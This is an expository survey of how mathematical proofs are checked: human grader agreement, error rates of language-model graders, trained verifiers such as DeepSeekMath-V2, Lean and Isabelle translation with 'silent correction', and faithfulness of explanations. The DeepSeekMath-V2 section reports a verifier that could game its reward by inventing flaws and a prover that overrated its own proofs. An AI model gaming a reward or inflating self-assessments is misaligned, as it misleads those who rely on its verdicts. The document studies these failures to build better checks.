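Human graders are the usual standard for prose proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) explains that their judgments are hard to replace because prose proofs cannot be checked automatically and grading them is often subjective. Studies tend to measure how often graders agree because there is no independent record of which grader was right.

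In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. The paper cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% for contests that grade solutions only as right or wrong.

We can roughly estimate the graders' error rate from that agreement rate. If each grader is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 9.6% gives e ≈ 5%. The true rate is higher if graders tend to miss the same errors.

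Graders' own confidence says little about this. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain.

### General language models as graders

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each with a verdict from experts. These are the error rates for five of the models:

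| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These proofs were unusually hard to judge because Kong and colleagues selected ones on which an automatic verifier gave different verdicts when run several times. Error rates on ordinary proofs should therefore be lower, and newer models probably do better too. But on problems that a model rarely solves, even the lowest of these false acceptance rates would mean that most of the rewarded proofs are wrong.

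Models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed well enough with the experts' for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

Other studies are more favorable to model graders. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably flagged wrong olympiad solutions, including subtly wrong ones, but were worse at awarding partial credit. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average grades that the grader and the experts gave each model correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

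Averages can hide many individual mistakes, though. A grader that is two points too generous on half of a model's solutions and two points too harsh on the other half gives the model the right average. The paper recommends keeping human checks for individual grades.

Ospanov and colleagues compared 20 models on the 48 olympiad solutions, which annotators had made by planting errors in correct ones. No model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers then tried a more elaborate method, in which a model writes a defense of every grade from 0 to 7 and repeatedly scores how fair these defenses are. In each round t, it examines the grade g with the highest value of

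μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the average fairness score of that grade so far, N_g is the number of times the model has examined it, and c is a constant. The first term favors grades that have looked fair, and the second favors grades that the model has rarely examined. This reduced the grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier method.

Using a strong model as a grader can be expensive. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 would cost about $4,800 to grade all the solutions in one benchmark. The study mostly used the cheaper gpt-oss-120b and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The cheaper model accepted 10 proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected and rejected 3 that GPT-5.4 accepted, a small fraction of the sample. In Kong and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b accepted 61.3% of the invalid proofs, so its error rate depends heavily on which proofs it grades. The comparison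 with GPT-5.4 would also miss any error that both models overlooked.

In research mathematics, it is hard even to judge whether an answer is correct. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) uses First Proof, a set of research questions written by mathematicians who also graded the answers. The paper notes that every step after a false claim may follow correctly from the one before, so a surface reading can miss the error.

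*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead uses papers whose authors later corrected an error. A verifier gets credit for naming the theorem that contained the error, or something inside that theorem. This measures how many known errors the verifier finds. False alarms are harder to count, because some of the other errors it reports may be real ones that nobody has noticed yet.

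### Models trained to check proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best-known attempt to train a verifier for prose proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its grade. Its reward was

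1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the predicted grade and s is the expert's. But with this reward alone, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right grade and inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by its score. The average quality of the analyses, as judged by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted grades remained as accurate as before.

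The verifier then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. When this model also had to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To discourage this, the team based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

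These scores measure the quality of the selected proofs, not the verifier's false acceptance rate. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all 64 missed it would be less than one in 10¹⁹. But if the model has not learned that a cited theorem needs an extra condition, all 64 checks may miss the flaw.

The same concern applies to the way the verifier improves. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human grades entirely, and these labels depended on flaws that the verifier itself found. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but a proof with a flaw that the verifier never notices would be labeled correct, and the verifier could then be trained on that label.

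Kong and colleagues trained a smaller verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model. Their system accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. Before training, the model accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of invalid ones. If its errors were independent across checks, requiring eight acceptances would mean accepting only about 2% of invalid proofs, but also only about 67% of valid ones.

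The trained system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. If it was equally accurate on both, it misjudged about 18% of each.

### Translating a solution into formal steps

Lean's kernel is far more reliable than any of these graders, but it can only check formal proofs. Several systems try to check solutions written in prose by translating them into a formal language and running a prover on the translation.

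*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used Isabelle to help choose among a language model's answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a model put the proposed answer into a formal statement and the argument into an outline, and Isabelle's automatic tools tried to fill the gaps. The system then chose the most common answer among the solutions that passed, or the most common answer overall if none passed.

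*Safe*, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), uses Lean to check individual steps instead of whole solutions. It assigns each step one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the solution.

Liu and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on the translation. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the problem asks for the original price. The model concludes that it was $36. With shorter names, the formal version of this step is:

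```lean
theorem shirt (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36 := by
  sorry
```

The translator has turned "60% off" into `h₁`, the hypothesis that the customer pays 40% of the original price. A prover then replaces `sorry` with a proof. Here it only has to divide 14.40 by 0.4.

Now suppose that the translator writes 0.6 instead of 0.4, as if the customer paid 60% of the price. The effect depends on the answer in the prose:

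| Answer in the prose | `h₁` in the translation | Formal claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 (right) | `sale = 0.4 * original` | True | The good step passes |
| $36 (right) | `sale = 0.6 * original` | False | The good step fails |
| $24 (wrong) | `sale = 0.4 * original` | False | The bad step fails |
| $24 (wrong) | `sale = 0.6 * original` | True | The bad step passes |

The outcome in the last row is especially likely if the translator copies the model's own misunderstanding of the discount. Most of the difficulty in a word problem like this is in understanding the English, which the kernel cannot check.

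### Translators that correct mistakes

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured both kinds of translation error. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as correct, and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. They then translated both versions into Lean and used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to try to prove or disprove each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has "silently corrected" the step, and if it disproves the translation of a true step, the translator has introduced an error.

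In one example, the researchers changed the value 45 to 51 in a step that also involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. The translator Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypotheses became contradictory and the false conclusion was provable.

All four specialized translators silently corrected many of the false steps, and the one that translated true steps best was among those that did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made such corrections much less often. The specialized translators probably do this because developers train them on true statements, so they learn to produce something provable.

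Zhou and colleagues had already guarded against contradictory hypotheses by discarding any statement from which Isabelle could prove `False`. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a similar check with numerical tests, and reports that these caught errors that every model judge missed. But the numerical tests work only for claims a computer can evaluate.

*Magenta* (2026) uses its instructions to a model judge to address silent correction. The judge must not solve the problem itself, and must approve a translation that faithfully states a wrong answer, which a prover can then reject.

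### Results compared with simpler methods

*HERMES*, by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), uses Lean while the model is still reasoning. The model submits an important step, and a translator makes up to four attempts to state it formally. Another model translates the Lean statement back into prose and compares it with the original. A prover then tries to prove both the step and its negation. HERMES reports whether the step was proved, disproved or left undecided, so the model can revise its approach before it builds on a mistake. It also stores proved steps for use as hypotheses later.

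These are results from all three systems, as the share of problems answered correctly:

| System, model and test | One solution | Most common answer | Best learned scorer or combination of scorers | With formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Minerva 62B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.6% | 67.2% (64 solutions) | Not tested | 79.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 49.1% | 50.5% (5 solutions) | 59.6% | 60.0% |
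| HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 60.0% (5 solutions) | 60.0% | 70.0% |

At least part of the gain that Zhou and colleagues found came from checking the answer rather than the reasoning. Choosing the most common answer solved 23.7% of the number theory problems. Their method solved 31.9% when it used the formal outline, and 29.2% when it skipped the outline and used Isabelle to try to prove the answer directly.

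Safe's formal checks added very little. Its 60.0% comes from combining Lean's results with a learned scorer that reached 58.1% alone. Combining two learned scorers without Lean gave 59.6%.

The gain for HERMES is larger, but it amounts to six more correct answers, from 15 to 21 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. The model also had to answer without its extended reasoning mode and within 8,192 tokens. Models that reason at length now solve nearly all AIME problems without Lean, so this gain may not carry over to them.

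None of these systems can certify a whole solution. About 71% of the steps in Liu and colleagues' data became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81.2% of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. A proved step is only weak evidence that the solution is right, because another step may be wrong.

A human audit in HERMES found that 86% of the translations on MATH-500 and 80% of those on AIME were faithful. The model submitted about ten steps per AIME problem, so if translation errors are independent, the chance that all ten translations are faithful is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

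Checking each step also takes extra computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven proof attempts per step and estimate that their method makes four to eight times as many model calls as a learned scorer. But Ospanov and colleagues report that HERMES used a quarter to a sixth as many reasoning tokens as methods that write five solutions and choose one, because it writes only one solution.

### The case for prose

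The olympiad results are a strong argument for informal methods. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fell one point short of a gold medal, even with people translating the problems for them. DeepSeekMath-V2 worked entirely in ordinary language, and its five solutions to the 2025 problems are worth 35 points, a gold-medal score. The problems and computing budgets were different, so this isn't a direct comparison of methods, but it shows that a model can reach this level without a formal proof.

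Prose also works in subjects that formal libraries barely cover. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability because stating even school problems in Isabelle would have required advanced theory. A year later, geometry was the most common topic among the steps that the prover in HERMES could neither prove nor disprove. The HERMES paper cites a count of about 5,800 entries for geometry in Mathlib, compared with over 56,000 for algebra.

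Someone still has to determine whether a prose proof is right. Experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's final solutions, which is manageable for a few competitions but not for hundreds of long papers. Passing 64 checks by the same model can't replace expert grading if those checks all miss the same kinds of errors.

The gap in coverage is also closing quickly. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he and a colleague began in February 2026 and formalized two of their research papers in Lean within about a month. He had attended about ten hours of classes on Lean and calls himself probably the worst student in the course. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since verified papers with the help of language models. The library lacked the basic theory of Banach lattices, which their work needed, so a collaborator added it within two months.

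Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and an error in one can ruin the whole argument. Once Lean has checked a part, he can take more risks with the others, though he still has to check the formal statements himself.

### OpenAI's retracted papers

OpenAI's October 2026 release lets us compare proofs with and without Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, though the 290 papers he counts are closer to 40%. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

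All three retracted papers lacked Lean code, which is what we would expect if formal checking prevents errors, but three papers are very weak evidence. If Lean code made no difference, each retracted paper would have a 55% to 60% chance of lacking it, and three unrelated retractions would all lack it about 17% to 21% of the time. But the same sign error led to all three retractions, so they are closer to a single case.

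The two groups may differ in other ways. OpenAI may have found it easier to formalize papers with simpler or more carefully written proofs. An attempt to formalize a wrong proof would also tend to fail, which would leave the paper in the group without Lean code. Such failures would still show that Lean is useful as a test, but the retraction rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. For the 38 or so papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, the code doesn't directly protect against an error in that theorem.

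### A valid proof with a wrong explanation

Suppose a model writes that the sum of two even numbers is even because adding two numbers of the same parity always gives another number of that parity. It then gives the Lean proof `by omega`, which Lean accepts because `omega` can handle this kind of arithmetic. But the explanation is wrong, since 1 and 3 are both odd and their sum, 4, is even.

A reader who sees the explanation beside a verified theorem may wrongly assume that Lean has checked both.

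Even a correct explanation may not describe how the model found the proof. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model finds a proof by trying standard tactics and afterwards writes a good textbook argument, the argument is correct but not faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers have to study the model itself, for example by changing part of its reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes.

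Checking each step in Lean comes closer to checking the explanation, but it still doesn't test the reason given for a step. In Safe and HERMES, a separate prover looks for its own proof of each step. If the model makes a true claim for a bad reason, the prover may still find a valid proof, and the step passes.

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the explanation, but anyone who wants to learn from the argument, or to predict how the model will reason about another problem, needs evidence that the kernel can't provide.

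### Beyond mathematics

Formal checking works outside mathematics wherever people can agree on a precise statement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that it had worked with the company Theorem to verify 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties, in some cases after fixing bugs. Earlier, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

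As with lean-zip, the guarantees are narrow. The proof for a library for RISC-V chips, for example, shows only that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

Written rules are harder to check formally because someone must first decide what they mean. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes a commercial system from Amazon that translates a company's policies into logic and then checks a model's answers against them. Experts can review the translated policy before anyone uses it. The paper reports over 99% "soundness" on data the system was not trained on. This figure is a measured success rate, not a guarantee like a kernel's soundness, because the system can still misread an answer or a rule. *VeriCoT* applies similar logical checks to individual reasoning steps outside mathematics and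 programming, and also checks what each step takes from its context.

A rule that allows refunds within 30 days is easy to write as a formula. To write a rule that requires "reasonable notice" as a formula, someone must first decide how many days are reasonable. The checker can then apply that decision consistently, but it can't show that the decision was right.

Many important claims, such as that a hiring process is fair or that a historian's explanation is convincing, have no formal statement that everyone accepts. Someone could define fairness as equal error rates for two groups and prove that a hiring program meets this definition. But people who define fairness differently could accept the proof and still consider the program unfair.
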